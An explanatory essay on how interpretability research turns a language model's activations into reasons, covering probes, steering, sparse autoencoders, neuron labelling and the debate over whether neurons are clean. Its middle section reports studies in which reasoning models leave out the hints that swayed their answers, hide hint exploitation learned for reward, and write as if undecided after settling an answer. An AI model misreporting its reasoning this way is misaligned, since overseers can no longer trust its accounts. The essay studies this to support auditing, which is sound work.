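# Turning a Neural Network's Internal Activity into Reasons People Can Understand

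## What has to be translated and what counts as a reason

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Its developers start with a network of simple arithmetic units and set its billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, at random. They then feed the network an enormous amount of text and adjust the parameters until it predicts well what comes next. Further training teaches the model to answer questions, write code or carry out tasks. The developers never write the rules for how it does this, and nobody knows how it works. With an open model, whose parameters the developer has published, anyone can inspect every number the program computes on the way to an answer. But a person cannot tell from those numbers alone why the model gave that answer, in the sense of the reason a doctor might give for prescribing a drug.

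Interpretability research tries to use the numbers inside a neural network to explain why it produces its outputs. An engineer may want such an explanation to fix a fault, an auditor to judge whether a model is fit for use in a hospital, and a rejected loan applicant to contest the decision. All of them need to know what there is to translate, and what makes a statement about it a reason rather than just a plausible remark.

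### From text to numbers and back

Before the model processes text, a small program called a tokenizer cuts it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A common word is usually one token, and an unusual surname may be four. The model has a fixed vocabulary of tokens (about 128,000 in Llama 3.1, a family of open models from Meta), and for each token it stores a list of numbers set during training. The model starts by looking up the list for each token in the text.

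The lists then pass through the layers, one after another. In each layer, attention first adds information from earlier tokens' lists to each token's list, so the list for "bank" comes out differently after "river" than after "mortgage". The neurons then work on each list separately. In the simplest design, a neuron multiplies each number in the list by a weight, adds up the products, and replaces the sum with zero if it is negative. The result sets how much of a fixed pattern the layer adds to the list. A token's list at a given layer is called an activation.

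After the last layer, the model converts the activation of the most recent token into a score for every entry in the vocabulary, turns the scores into probabilities and draws one token. It then adds that token to the text and runs the computation again. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (Choi, 2026) describes this loop as one fixed function applied repeatedly, with only the text changing between rounds. Each activation depends only on its own token and earlier ones.

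Even small models produce many of these numbers. According to *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (Han, Kim and Jeon, 2026), Qwen3.5-4B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, has 32 layers and 2,560 numbers in each activation, while Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 numbers in each. Meta's configuration file for Llama-3.1-8B lists 32 layers with 14,336 neurons each, or about 459,000 neurons in total. With 4,096 numbers at each of 32 layers, Llama-3.1-8B produces 131,072 numbers per token, or about 131 million for a thousand-token answer. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model used in several of the experiments below, has 671 billion parameters, compared with 8 billion for this Llama.

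Nobody can read 131 million numbers, so researchers look for patterns in them. A feature is a direction or pattern in the activations that stands for one thing, such as "Texas". An activation with 4,096 numbers is a point in a space of 4,096 dimensions, and the more strongly the thing is present, the further the point lies along the feature's direction. Most neurons don't stand for just one thing. Researchers explain this by superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has neurons by letting them overlap.

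Two tools will come up constantly. A probe is a small classifier that reads one property from an activation. Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, use about the plainest kind there is:

$$m = \sigma(w^\top h + b)$$

Here $h$ is the activation, $w$ is a list of weights with one entry for each number in $h$, $b$ is a constant, and $\sigma$ maps the total to a number between 0 and 1. To build such a probe, a researcher collects activations for which the right answer is known and adjusts $w$ and $b$ until $m$ is high for the yes cases and low for the no cases. If the probe works on new examples, the activations contain information that a small classifier can pick up, but the model itself may not use it.

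Steering tests whether a feature affects the model's answer. The researcher stops the computation at some layer, changes the activation, typically by adding or subtracting a multiple of the feature's direction ($h' = h + \alpha v$), and then runs the remaining layers. If the explanation is that the model answered as it did because of feature $v$, removing $v$ should change the answer in the predicted way.

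### Reasons people had and reasons they acted on

Suppose a bank clerk turns down a loan application. The applicant's income is too low to cover the repayments. The clerk knows this, and knows that the bank's rules require him to refuse in such cases. But he decided to refuse when he read the address, because he dislikes people from that district. When the applicant asks why, the clerk cites the income.

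The clerk's facts are true, and the refusal may even be correct, but he has given a false account of why he refused. Philosophers distinguish a justifying reason, a consideration that counts in favour of an act whether or not anybody acted on it, from a motivating reason, the consideration that in fact led the agent to act. The income was a justifying reason for the refusal, but the clerk's motivating reason was the address.

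The "because" in "he refused because of the address" seems to work like the "because" in "the bridge fell because of the flood". In the 1950s, many philosophers influenced by Wittgenstein denied that it does, since they thought reasons were not causes. They held that giving a reason means redescribing an act so that it makes sense, as when we explain a driver's raised arm by saying that she was signalling a turn. They also argued that a cause must be distinct from its effect, but wanting to switch on the light and switching it on are connected in meaning, so the want can't be the cause.

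The American philosopher Donald Davidson replied in "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" (1963). He defined the primary reason for an act as a pair consisting of a favourable attitude towards acts of some kind (wanting, valuing, feeling obliged) and a belief that this act is of that kind. He agreed that citing the pair makes the act intelligible, but argued that someone can have such a pair and perform the act without performing it for that reason. The clerk, for example, had an income-based reason and an address-based reason, and either makes sense of the refusal. Making sense of the refusal therefore cannot be what separates the reason he acted on from the one he merely had. On Davidson's proposal, the reason he acted on is the one that caused the refusal. Anyone who rejects this needs another account of what "because" means when we give the reason someone acted on. Davidson answered the argument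 from logic by saying that whether one event causes another doesn't depend on how we describe them. The fire had a cause even though "The cause of the fire caused the fire" is true by its wording.

A desire or belief can cause an action without being the reason for it. Davidson later described a climber who wants to be rid of the weight of another man on his rope, knows that loosening his grip would do it, and is so unnerved by the thought that his hand slips. His desire and belief caused his grip to loosen, but he did not loosen it for that reason. They have to cause the action in the right way, and philosophers have not agreed on what that way is. Steering has a similar problem, since a large enough push to an activation changes the output simply by breaking the computation.

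Whether a language model has wants or beliefs is a matter of dispute, and a translation of its activations can leave the dispute alone. The shape of Davidson's argument carries over without it. A primary reason has a content that one can put into words, the agent must actually have had it, and it must have been at work in the act. A translation that is to count as giving the model's reason therefore has to meet three demands:

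1. It names a consideration, something that a person could weigh for or against the output, in words that the person understands.
2. The model represented that consideration while it produced the output.
3. The consideration made a difference: without it the output would have been different, or at least less likely.

Suppose a language model, rather than a clerk, turns down an application. "Neuron 9,112 in layer 20 was high" may be true and may even be the cause, but it doesn't name a consideration. "The applicant has a criminal record" does, but it fails if nothing in the application or the activations represented a criminal record. "Her income is too low" might meet both requirements, since a probe may well find her income in the activations, and still be an excuse if her income didn't affect the decision. To rule that out, we also have to require that the stated reason made a difference.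 This requirement runs into trouble if her income and her address would each have been enough for a rejection. Removing either one then changes nothing, although one would hesitate to call both irrelevant.

Some people think that translating a network's activations is the wrong goal. Choi argues that someone who asks a model "why did you say that?" usually wants a justification, meaning reasons that would make sense of the answer if they were true, rather than the chain of activations that produced it. A model can give one by continuing to predict the next token with its earlier answer as part of the text, and Choi counts the justification as correct when it fits the facts of the domain. On this view people don't do any better, since they don't report the activity of their brain cells when they explain a remark.

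That is right for many questions. If a model produces a proof, a mathematician needs the proof to be valid and can ignore how the model found it. But the loan applicant can't ignore how the model reached its decision, and neither can anyone who wants to predict what it will do with the next application. Choi's choice between a story about content and a trace of the mechanism also leaves out the case Davidson cared about. "He refused because of the address" is a statement about content that doesn't mention brain cells, yet whether it is true depends on what led the clerk to refuse. The three demands require statements of that kind. A model that answers "why?" has access, through attention, to the activations of its earlier answer, so an accurate report is possible. But the same process would produce an equally fluent justification even if it didn't use those activations.

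### Why the written reasoning does not settle it

Many current models write a chain of thought, often thousands of tokens long, before they answer. Their developers train them to do this by rewarding correct final answers. The chain of thought seems to be a ready-made translation of the model's internal activity, because it names considerations in words. Its tokens also come before the answer and feed into it, so these considerations are more likely to have influenced the answer than those in an excuse made up afterwards.

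Researchers can test whether a model's chain of thought states its reasons by adding a hint to a question. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025) did this with multiple-choice questions and six types of hint. The experimenters ask the model each question with and without the hint. If the answer moves to the option that the hint favours, they know without looking inside the model that the hint influenced it, and they check whether the chain of thought mentions the hint. According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), which summarises these results and repeats the experiment on other models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in only 25% of such cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Chen and colleagues also found that when training taught a model to exploit hints for reward, it mentioned them less than 2% of the time.

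Young ran 12 open models on 498 questions from two standard tests, MMLU (broad, up to professional level) and GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science), always hinting at a wrong answer. A second model, Claude Sonnet 4, judged whether the chain of thought acknowledged the hint as something the answer rested on. Over the 10,276 answers that text hints had swayed, the rate was 69.7%. The best model reached 89.9% and the worst 39.7%, and size did not predict which would do well. The type of hint mattered a good deal:

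| Hint | What the added text claimed | Swayed answers | Share acknowledging it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | the model chose this option in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% |
| Sycophancy | a Stanford professor favours this option | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| Metadata | tags on the question list this option as the key | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| Grader | the automatic grader expects this letter | 2,829 | 77.7% |
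| Unethical information | the answer comes from unauthorised access to the key | 3,232 | 79.4% |

These rates depend heavily on how they are measured. When Young scored the same answers with keyword matching backed by a panel of three other models, the overall rate rose to 82.6%, and Qwen3.5-27B's rose from 68.3% to 98.9%. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's test against 39% in the original experiment, a difference Young attributes to blunter hints, a possibly updated model and a looser standard for what counts as acknowledgement. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, got 59% for the same model with another set of cues. Anyone who quotes a single faithfulness rate for a model should therefore say which test it came from. Chua and Evans did find a large improvement over older models, since the DeepSeek model without reasoning training described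 the cue's influence only 7% of the time.

Even for Young's best model under the stricter judge, which is the most favourable reading, the chain of thought omits the hint in one out of ten answers that the hint swayed, and readers can't tell from the text which one. People who see only the final answer are much less likely to learn about the hint. By a rough keyword count, the 12 models mentioned it in about 87.5% of chains of thought and about 28.6% of final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, the figures were 93% and zero.

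The hint experiments show that a chain of thought can leave something out. Two studies from 2026 test whether it contributes to the answer at all. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) tried to predict the final answers of DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B from partial chains of thought in three ways. A probe predicted the answer from activations pooled over all the tokens so far. Forced answering cut the reasoning off and made the model answer immediately. Gemini 2.5 Flash read the text up to that point and judged whether it had settled on an answer. Where the probe and forced answering predict the final answer well before Gemini can, the model is writing as if undecided after its answer is fixed.

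On MMLU, the probe's accuracy rose far ahead of the reader's. In 215 of 522 chains of thought from DeepSeek-R1 (about 41%), the probe started at 90% confidence or more in the eventual answer and never dropped below that. On a question about what the term "New World Order" meant, the probe was over 90% confident as soon as the prompt ended, but the model then wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times. Boppana and colleagues compared how fast the probe's accuracy and the reader's accuracy climbed over the course of the reasoning. A difference of zero means that the text and the internals keep pace, and the average for DeepSeek-R1 was 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA Diamond. The written reasoning on hard questions therefore looks real, at least for this model, though GPT-OSS still showed a difference of 0.227 on GPQA Diamond. Some chains of thought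 on easier questions also contributed to the answer. On a Python question, the probe leaned towards the answer that was right for Python 2, then switched at about the point where the model wrote that the question was about Python 3.

Datta and colleagues used only forced answering, applied after every sentence of the reasoning, to record what the model would have answered had it stopped there. For Qwen3-4B, a small open model, that answer changed in only 32% of queries, and after the last change the model went on for another 760 tokens on average. These headline figures are close to those the researchers got after smoothing, which counts a new answer only once it has held for several sentences in a row. Without smoothing, the average across their four types of task is nearer 550 tokens. The type of task matters more than the smoothing. The unsmoothed answer never changed in 97.7% of cases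 when the model had to pick a software tool, but in only 19.4% of mathematics problems with numerical answers.

These results undercut the assumption that a chain of thought shows how the model reached its answer. But an answer that never changes doesn't prove that the reasoning served no purpose. A person who checks a strong hunch and finds it correct keeps the same answer, though the check could have changed her mind.

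Han and colleagues found a weakness in this kind of probe evidence. Just before a model writes a candidate answer, its activation has to carry that candidate, so a probe may be detecting the next word and not a settled conclusion. They tested this on a synthetic puzzle with several named candidates, using the token right before the reasoning first mentioned a wrong one. They trained the same type of probe to predict either the name about to appear or the final answer. For Qwen3.5-4B, the probe predicted the upcoming name 96.6% of the time, compared with 23.4% by chance, but predicted the final answer only 22.1% of the time, barely above the 18.6% expected by chance. For Qwen3-8B on 467 MMLU questions, the final answer was much easier to predict than the upcoming candidate. The researchers do not claim to know why the results differed, because the model, task and probe all changed between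 the two settings.

The worry probably does not overturn the result on MMLU. Forced answering, which involves no probe, agreed with the probes there, and Han's own MMLU test points the same way. But a probe's ability to read the answer does not by itself show that the model had decided, and showing that requires an intervention. Han and colleagues tried one, but it failed the checks they had set in advance, so they drew no causal conclusion.

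*Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues, 2026) tests which steps in a chain of thought matter, in the sense that the model cannot reach the right answer without them. It uses only mathematics problems that a model got wrong at least four times out of five when it had to answer immediately, so the chain of thought as a whole clearly matters. Probes on each step's activations distinguished important steps from removable ones with at least 80% accuracy, where chance is 50%. Gemini 2.5 Pro, reading the text of the reasoning, reached at most 60%. The labels came from a method that itself uses the model's internals, which may favour the probes, though the paper repeats the test with other labels as a control. These results suggest that even when a chain of thought is honest and necessary, a reader can be almost unable to tell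 which steps the answer depended on.

Asking a model for written reasoning can change the behaviour one wants to explain. In *Why2Speak*, Mendi and Bent (2026) had Qwen3-8B judge when an assistant should speak up in a group conversation and when it should stay silent. Without written reasoning, the model spoke at 98.9% of the moments when it should have stayed silent and missed 2.6% of the moments when it should have spoken. With reasoning, these rates were 23.2% and 57.9%. The decision became readable in the activations only during the reasoning, so the text did not merely justify a decision already made. But an auditor who turns reasoning on to learn why the model behaves as it does without it will be studying a different policy.

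Even so, the chain of thought may well be informative enough to help a monitor catch bad behaviour, as some researchers argue, without giving the reason for a particular answer. Checking whether it meets the requirements of presence and difference means examining the activations.

### Three things to ask for

People examine a model's activations for one of three purposes. One is a single check, which tests whether a particular concept is present, such as whether the activations represented "this is a test" while the model answered a safety inspector's question. Because the concept is chosen in advance, only its presence has to be established, and a good probe may be enough.

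A single-case account explains why the model gave one particular output, such as a recommendation to refuse a certain applicant. This time the investigator has to find the consideration among a hundred million or more numbers instead of being given it, then put it into words and show that it made the difference to the output.

A whole-model account describes what drives the model in general, including whether an applicant's address affects its recommendations across all the applications it will ever receive. A true account of one refusal doesn't show this, since the model may refuse the next applicant because of her income.

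## Splitting a network's activity into parts and naming them

To name the consideration behind a model's answer, a researcher first has to decide which parts of the network can be named. Neurons are the obvious choice because the network already comes divided into them. Llama-3.1-8B has about 459,000, a long but manageable list. If each neuron stood for one thing, a researcher could write a dictionary with one entry per neuron and look up the ones that were active when the model turned the applicant down.

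### Why neurons looked like the wrong unit

Researchers who tried this mostly found the results confusing. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a typical attempt on ResNet50, a network that sorts images into categories. One neuron responded strongly to lipstick and wild boars, another to clock faces, tall ground-walking birds and combination locks, and a third to hedge mazes and toy terriers. In the best-known case, a neuron in InceptionV1, an image network that Google built in 2014, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Language models have such neurons too. In one small model, a neuron responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

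Researchers call a neuron polysemantic if it responds to unrelated things. When such a neuron is labeled "lipstick or wild boars," a reader can't tell from the label which of the two the network detected.

Simple algebra partly explains why concepts need not line up with single neurons. Suppose a network stores two concepts, each in its own neuron. Rotating the two stored numbers by 45 degrees spreads each concept over both neurons, but the output stays the same if the next stage begins by undoing the rotation. Adding and multiplying therefore don't favor storing each concept in its own neuron. The step that replaces negative sums with zero acts on each neuron separately, so it does make the network more likely to use single neurons, but only somewhat.

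A network may also not give each concept its own neuron because it has more concepts to represent than neurons, which leads to superposition. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* explains this with five concepts that share two neurons. The outputs of the two neurons are the coordinates of a point in a plane. Each concept, A to E, has a direction in that plane, 72 degrees from the next, like the points of a star. Multiplying the point's coordinates by the matching coordinates of a concept's direction and adding the results gives a reading of how strongly that concept is present, as a probe does.

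If A alone is present with strength 1, the reading for A is 1. The readings for its neighbours B and E are about 0.31 (the cosine of 72 degrees), and those for C and D are about −0.81. A cut-off a little above 0.31 therefore correctly leaves only A. If A and C are both present with strength 1, their readings fall to 0.19 each because they partly cancel, while B, which lies between them, gets 0.62. The same cut-off then removes A and C and leaves only B, which is absent.

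Storing more concepts than there are dimensions works only when the concepts rarely occur together. Most concepts are rare, and almost no sentence mentions both Texas and wild boars, for example, so a network that stores five concepts in two dimensions only occasionally mixes them up. The advantage grows with more dimensions, because a space of several thousand dimensions has room for far more than several thousand directions that are nearly at right angles. Astral Codex Ten also describes a larger toy network in which 400 features share 30 neurons.

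In the five-concept example, the first neuron is active for A, B and E, so anyone who looked at it alone would call it polysemantic. Superposition also predicts that the meanings that share a neuron should be unrelated, because related concepts tend to appear together and would interfere.

### Learning a list of features

If superposition is right, the things worth naming are directions in the activations, and there are more of them than an activation has numbers. Researchers therefore try to learn the list of directions from the activations themselves. The usual tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few features from a large learned list. It works in two steps:

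$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W h + b), \qquad \hat{h} = c + \sum_i f_i\, d_i$$

Here $h$ is the activation and $f$ is a list of strengths, one for each feature. ReLU is the rule that replaces negative numbers with zero. Each $d_i$ is a feature's direction, $\hat{h}$ is the rebuilt activation, and $W$, $b$, $c$ and the directions are numbers that training sets. Training runs millions of activations through the SAE and adjusts those numbers to make this quantity small:

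$$L = \lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the real activation and the rebuilt one. The second is the sparsity penalty, which is $\lambda$ times the sum of the strengths of the features in use. Without the penalty, the SAE could rebuild an activation from thousands of features at once, too many for a person to interpret. The directions must also have length 1. Otherwise, the SAE could shrink the penalty without using fewer features, by making the strengths tiny and the directions enormous.

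Take an activation with three numbers, $h = (3, 4, 0.5)$, from a question about Austin, and suppose the list has four features, with $c$ equal to zero. "Texas" has the direction $(1, 0, 0)$, "capital city" has $(0, 1, 0)$, "question" has $(0, 0, 1)$, and "Austin" has $(0.6, 0.8, 0)$. There are several ways to write the activation as a sum:

| Features in use, with strengths | Error | Sum of strengths | $L$ if $\lambda = 0.2$ | $L$ if $\lambda = 1$ |
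|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas 3, capital city 4, question 0.5 | 0 | 7.5 | 1.5 | 7.5 |
| Austin 5, question 0.5 | 0 | 5.5 | 1.1 | 5.5 |
| Austin 5 | 0.25 | 5 | 1.25 | 5.25 |

With the low penalty weight, the best of these is Austin plus question. With the high one, the best choice drops "question" and accepts the error, so whether an investigator sees that feature depends on the chosen penalty weight. The penalty also makes the SAE slightly understate how strongly a feature is present. At $\lambda = 0.2$, lowering Austin's strength from 5 to 4.9 adds 0.01 to the error but takes 0.02 off the penalty.

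Real lists are much longer. One SAE that Google DeepMind released for its open model Gemma 2 27B has about 131,000 features for activations of 4,608 numbers, and it covers only one of the model's 46 layers.

### Writing a label and scoring it

An SAE produces directions without names, and 131,000 are too many for people to name by hand, so researchers have another language model name them. The method is much the same for features and neurons. Researchers run a large body of text through the network and collect the passages that activate the feature or neuron most strongly. They show these passages to the labelling model, often with the words that the feature or neuron makes more likely to come next, and ask for a short description.

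Neuronpedia, a public website that catalogues features and neurons, shows how some labelling models choose labels. One model was labelling a unit whose strongest token was "extra", followed in one passage by "mile", in texts about service, volunteering and accommodating people. The unit promoted words including "extra" and "spur", and also "neighboring", which the model could not explain. The model considered "extra mile", "extra mile service" and "going the extra mile", and chose "extra mile". In another case, the instructions specified 3 to 20 words, and the model alternated between listing "he" and "she" and using a more general label such as "gendered pronouns".

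A description that fits the passages that activate a neuron most strongly may still be wrong, so researchers score it on text that the labelling model has not seen. OpenAI did this in 2023 for every neuron of GPT-2 XL, an early language model with 307,200 neurons. GPT-4 wrote each description, then used only that description to predict how active the neuron would be on each token of new passages. The score was essentially the correlation between the predicted and real activity, so a perfect description gets 1 and a useless one gets about 0.

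A unit's activity on the tokens of "They went the extra mile" might be 0, 0, 0, 9 and 3. Given the description "the idiom 'the extra mile'", the predicting model might guess 0, 0, 0, 10 and 10, which has a correlation of 0.84 with the actual activity. Given "the word 'extra'", it might guess 0, 0, 0, 10 and 0, which scores 0.94. If the test also includes "The hotel charged extra", where the unit's activity is 0 throughout, the first description correctly leads the model to predict 0 for every token, but the second leads it to predict 10 on "extra". Over both sentences, the first description scores 0.87 and the second 0.59. Which description scores higher therefore depends on whether the test includes a sentence that uses the word without the idiom.

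Automatically generated labels for the same feature can disagree. Neuronpedia gives two descriptions of one feature in Gemma 2 27B. The label from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite is "recursive programming concepts", while the one from OpenAI's o4-mini says that the feature responds to the letters "recurs". Both fit passages about programming that contain the word "recursive". Under the first label, though, the feature should also respond to a program that calls itself without using the word, and only that label would let an auditor say that the model was thinking about recursion. For another feature, Neuronpedia has one label about job titles and professional roles and another about technical action words, including file names in computer code.

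A single label per neuron may also be the wrong goal. *NeuronScope* (2026) uses several cooperating models to split what a neuron responds to into small, falsifiable conditions, group them by similarity, and describe each group separately. One neuron had a group for causation and another for the use of prepositions. In layer 5 of Llama-3.1-8B, one version of the method produced an average of about five groups per neuron. Describing the groups separately gives a better but longer account of each neuron, and each description adds to the cost of running the labelling model.

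### Faults in the lists

The toy example shows a fault of SAEs that researchers call absorption. Its activation came from a question about a Texan city, but the lowest-penalty ways of writing it left "Texas" at zero because "Austin" already accounted for that part of the activation. A feature labeled "Texas" can therefore respond to most texts about Texas but stay inactive on those where a more specific feature replaces it. Someone who checks only the "Texas" feature in those cases will wrongly conclude that the model wasn't representing Texas. These gaps are hard to notice because the label fits the passages that activate the feature most strongly.

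Splitting is a related problem. When researchers train a longer list on the same activations, a feature like "Austin" may split into several, such as Austin in travel writing and Austin in news about state politics. These distinctions may be real, but the number of concepts in the model then seems to depend on the length of the list, and researchers have no obvious way to choose the right length.

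A sparse autoencoder reconstructs a network's activity imperfectly, and whatever it fails to rebuild has no features or labels. Rare concepts are the most likely to be missing because they contribute little to the training error, but an auditor may well care about one of them. Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown* quotes Chris Olah, who leads interpretability research at Anthropic, suggesting that much of the network might be "effectively unobservable dark matter".

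Two SAEs trained on the same activations from different random starting values can also produce partly different lists of features. Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far* counts this among the method's disappointments, noting that different teams got different lists. It also cites a feature for "God" that responds more loosely than its label suggests. If there were one true list of the model's concepts, independent attempts should converge on it. The lists may still be useful, but an auditor can conclude less from a missing feature than it seems. SAEs also yield features that people can name even when the network's parameters are random.

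In 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported testing SAEs on detecting prompts with harmful intent, including prompts unlike those in the training data. A probe on the raw activations did better than a probe that could use only a few SAE features, and the SAE probe generalized worse to unfamiliar prompts. Training SAEs on chat data narrowed the gap but did not close it. In the fireside chat *White-box Methods for AI Control*, Joshua Clymer asked Neel Nanda, who leads the team, whether they had given up on SAEs. Nanda answered "Basically," and explained that a year earlier he had thought SAEs had a decent chance of being a really big deal.

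The team moved most of its effort elsewhere, and Nanda has since said he no longer sees a path to a deep and reliable understanding of what models are thinking. But the result is only limited evidence against SAEs, because the researchers chose the concept, harmful intent, in advance and had labelled examples of it. A probe should beat an SAE under those conditions. The case for SAEs was always strongest where nobody knows what to look for, which this comparison doesn't test.

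SAEs have also had trouble with steering. According to the subtitle of *AxBench*, even simple baselines outperform SAEs, but a paper written in response reports that SAEs can outperform simple baselines. *Methodological disaster zone*, a Stanford page about the dispute, names both papers. Goodfire, an interpretability company, trained an SAE on Llama-3-8B with conversations from a public chat collection, labelled the features automatically and let visitors steer the model with them. It had retired the demonstration by February 2026.

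### Are neurons clean after all?

The most prominent argument for going back to neurons also came from Goodfire, which published Nick Cammarata's essay "Neural Networks Are Already Clean" on 15 October 2026. Cammarata argues that the evidence for superposition was misread, rejecting a view he had helped to create. He co-authored the 2020 paper that presented the cat-and-car neuron as a mixture of unrelated things, and three years later he started OpenAI's project to label neurons automatically.

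He began with the neuron in InceptionV1. He looked again at the images that activated it most and decided that they shared a V shape. Cats' faces taper to a point, and so does the front of a car seen at an angle. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*, the neuron also responds to fox faces and V-shaped flames, while rounded shapes lower its activation. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* adds that it responds to pool tables, but not to a dobermann's head or a snail's shell.

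The dobermann and the snail are a better test of the "V shape" label than the cats and cars. The label was a guess made after seeing the cat and car images, so it was almost certain to fit them, but it could have failed on the other two. Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* reports that Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October to clarify that the neuron still detects cats and cars, with the V shape as their common feature. That is a weaker claim than replacing one label with another, and it's still impossible to tell from this neuron whether the network detected a cat.

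Cammarata calls the general pattern recursive generalization. A neuron first detects one thing, and during training it comes to detect related things, then things related to those. One neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which contains neither string. Someone who saw only the trained neuron might think it responded to a random mixture. Another neuron responded mostly to "pr", but also to some Bengali text and to strings of scrambled characters in web addresses. When Cammarata decoded the addresses, he found words containing "pr".

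Under superposition, a neuron combines unrelated meanings that rarely occur together, whereas under recursive generalization it combines meanings that the network treats as similar. Cammarata allows that superposition may occur, but thinks that bad tools, bad descriptions, badly trained networks and recursive generalization explain most of what looked like it. He also used to think of neurons as nouns, such as "car", but now thinks a label should describe what a neuron lets through and what it keeps out.

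To see how common the pattern is, he used AI tools to help audit neurons in Qwen3-32B. A neuron's output in this model can be positive or negative, so the audit treats the two sides, or poles, separately. He estimates that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% are not yet understood. He reports similar results for much larger models and calls the audit preliminary.

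The percentages are of poles, and each neuron has two. If the clean poles were scattered at random, about 81% of neurons would be clean on both sides. Qwen3-32B has 64 layers of 25,600 neurons, or about 3.3 million poles, so the 2 to 4% that nobody understands would be between 65,000 and 130,000 poles. How much they matter depends on what they do.

### What the percentages compare

Press reports compare the new figures with one from 2023, when Cammarata and his colleagues at OpenAI could interpret only 1.7% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL. He now estimates that about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons from the same model have just one main meaning, and the figure for Qwen3-32B is 90%. Zvi Mowshowitz, who called the essay good work in a long review on his blog, thezvi, objects that the 1.7% and 90% figures are not directly comparable.

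One reason the figures differ is that the 90% comes from a far larger and newer network, and Cammarata thinks that larger models have narrower neurons that are easier to recognise. The 1.7% and the 70% both come from GPT-2 XL, but they use different standards. The 1.7% are the 5,203 neurons whose automatic description scored above 0.7 when GPT-4 used it to predict their activity. A score of 0.7 means that the description accounts for about half of the variation. The 70% are neurons that have one main meaning in Cammarata's judgement.

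A neuron can easily pass the second standard and fail the first. If its strongest responses share one main meaning, but it also responds to several related meanings and weakly to a good deal of other text, a description of the main meaning will predict its activity badly. A low score in 2023 could also have come from GPT-4 writing a poor description of a neuron with one clear meaning. Today's models write better descriptions, which must account for some of the increase. The sample size is a much smaller concern, since with 500 neurons chance alone would move the figure by about four points either way.

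To find out how much of the increase is real, someone could write new descriptions of the same 500 neurons with today's tools and score them as OpenAI did in 2023. The share scoring above 0.7 would then be comparable with 1.7%. It might be far higher but still far below 70%.

### The replies

An OpenAI employee who posts as roon wrote that the essay might be remembered as a major moment in scientific history. IBTimes UK reports that Neel Nanda found the work interesting but thought it changed little about the field's overall outlook. He thinks the essay defines a single meaning too loosely, and several of its examples still look polysemantic to him. The dispute is partly about how to count a neuron's meanings. *NeuronScope* lists about five groups of conditions for a typical neuron, but a generous reader could describe some of the same neurons as having one main function with four offshoots.

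A common thread is easier to find when the standard is looser. Hyperdimensional, a newsletter sympathetic to Cammarata, illustrates his idea with an invented neuron that responds to red sports cars, shotguns, kiwifruit, ceramic tiles, racing-bicycle parts, warships, cigarette-wrapping machines and insulin, all of which Italy makes. The example shows that an apparent jumble can have a hidden order, but also how willing a clever reader is to find one, since most large economies make most of those things. The label "made in Italy" would be credible if the neuron also responded to Italian marble and did not respond to Japanese bicycle parts. A label that nobody has tested on such cases should not count towards the 90%.

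Nanda also worries that understanding some of what a neuron does won't guarantee a complete picture. Hindustan Times gives the joking example of a neuron for pointed objects that could be part of a plan to take over the world when it is active together with one for socks. Knowing what each neuron means separately isn't enough to know what a combination of them means. Cammarata, by contrast, expects scale to help. He compares the work to a jigsaw puzzle, in which each piece understood limits what the neighbouring pieces can be.

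Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has argued for decades that advanced AI could kill everyone, replied with a parable that IBTimes UK calls the sharpest sceptical reaction. Mowshowitz thinks he is slightly less pessimistic than before.

Researchers at Transluce, a non-profit laboratory, including Jacob Steinhardt and Sarah Schwettmann, had made a related case for neurons nine months before the essay. Their result, reported in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026), is that neurons are as sparse as SAE features, meaning that a researcher needs no more of them to account for what a model does on a task. This weakens the case for SAEs, which add a second network with faults of its own. But it supports Cammarata only in part, because a short list of neurons can account for the model's behavior even if each neuron has several meanings.

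Superposition would remain even if each neuron had a single clear meaning. Llama-3.1-8B has about a hundred times as many neurons as an activation has numbers, so the patterns that the neurons add to the activation can't all be at right angles, and some must overlap. Researchers can avoid this overlap by looking at the neurons before their patterns are added together, but they can't avoid it when they read activations.

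### Testing a named group

In an experiment in the same essay, Qwen3-32B answered a riddle about *The Lion King* with "Scar". When Cammarata removed a group of 18 neurons that he had labelled "Lion King", the model answered "Simba". The probability of "Scar" was 0.24 without the group, and 0.91 when he instead removed 18 random neurons from the same layers. This shows that the neurons affected the answer, which a label based on passages that strongly activate them cannot show.

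The essay doesn't state how Cammarata chose the number 18 or how he removed the neurons. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, asked how much a result like Cammarata's reveals about the particular neurons in the group. He tested three smaller models on two-step questions. One question starts from *The Lion King* and asks for Scar, so the model first has to work out the unnamed main character, Simba. For each question, Yavuz chose 12 neurons and tried all 4,096 combinations of them. Instead of removing the neurons, he gave them the values they take when the model answers only the first step. This changed the preferred answer from "Scar" to "Simba", or the equivalent, on 28 of 32 questions, while random neurons never did.

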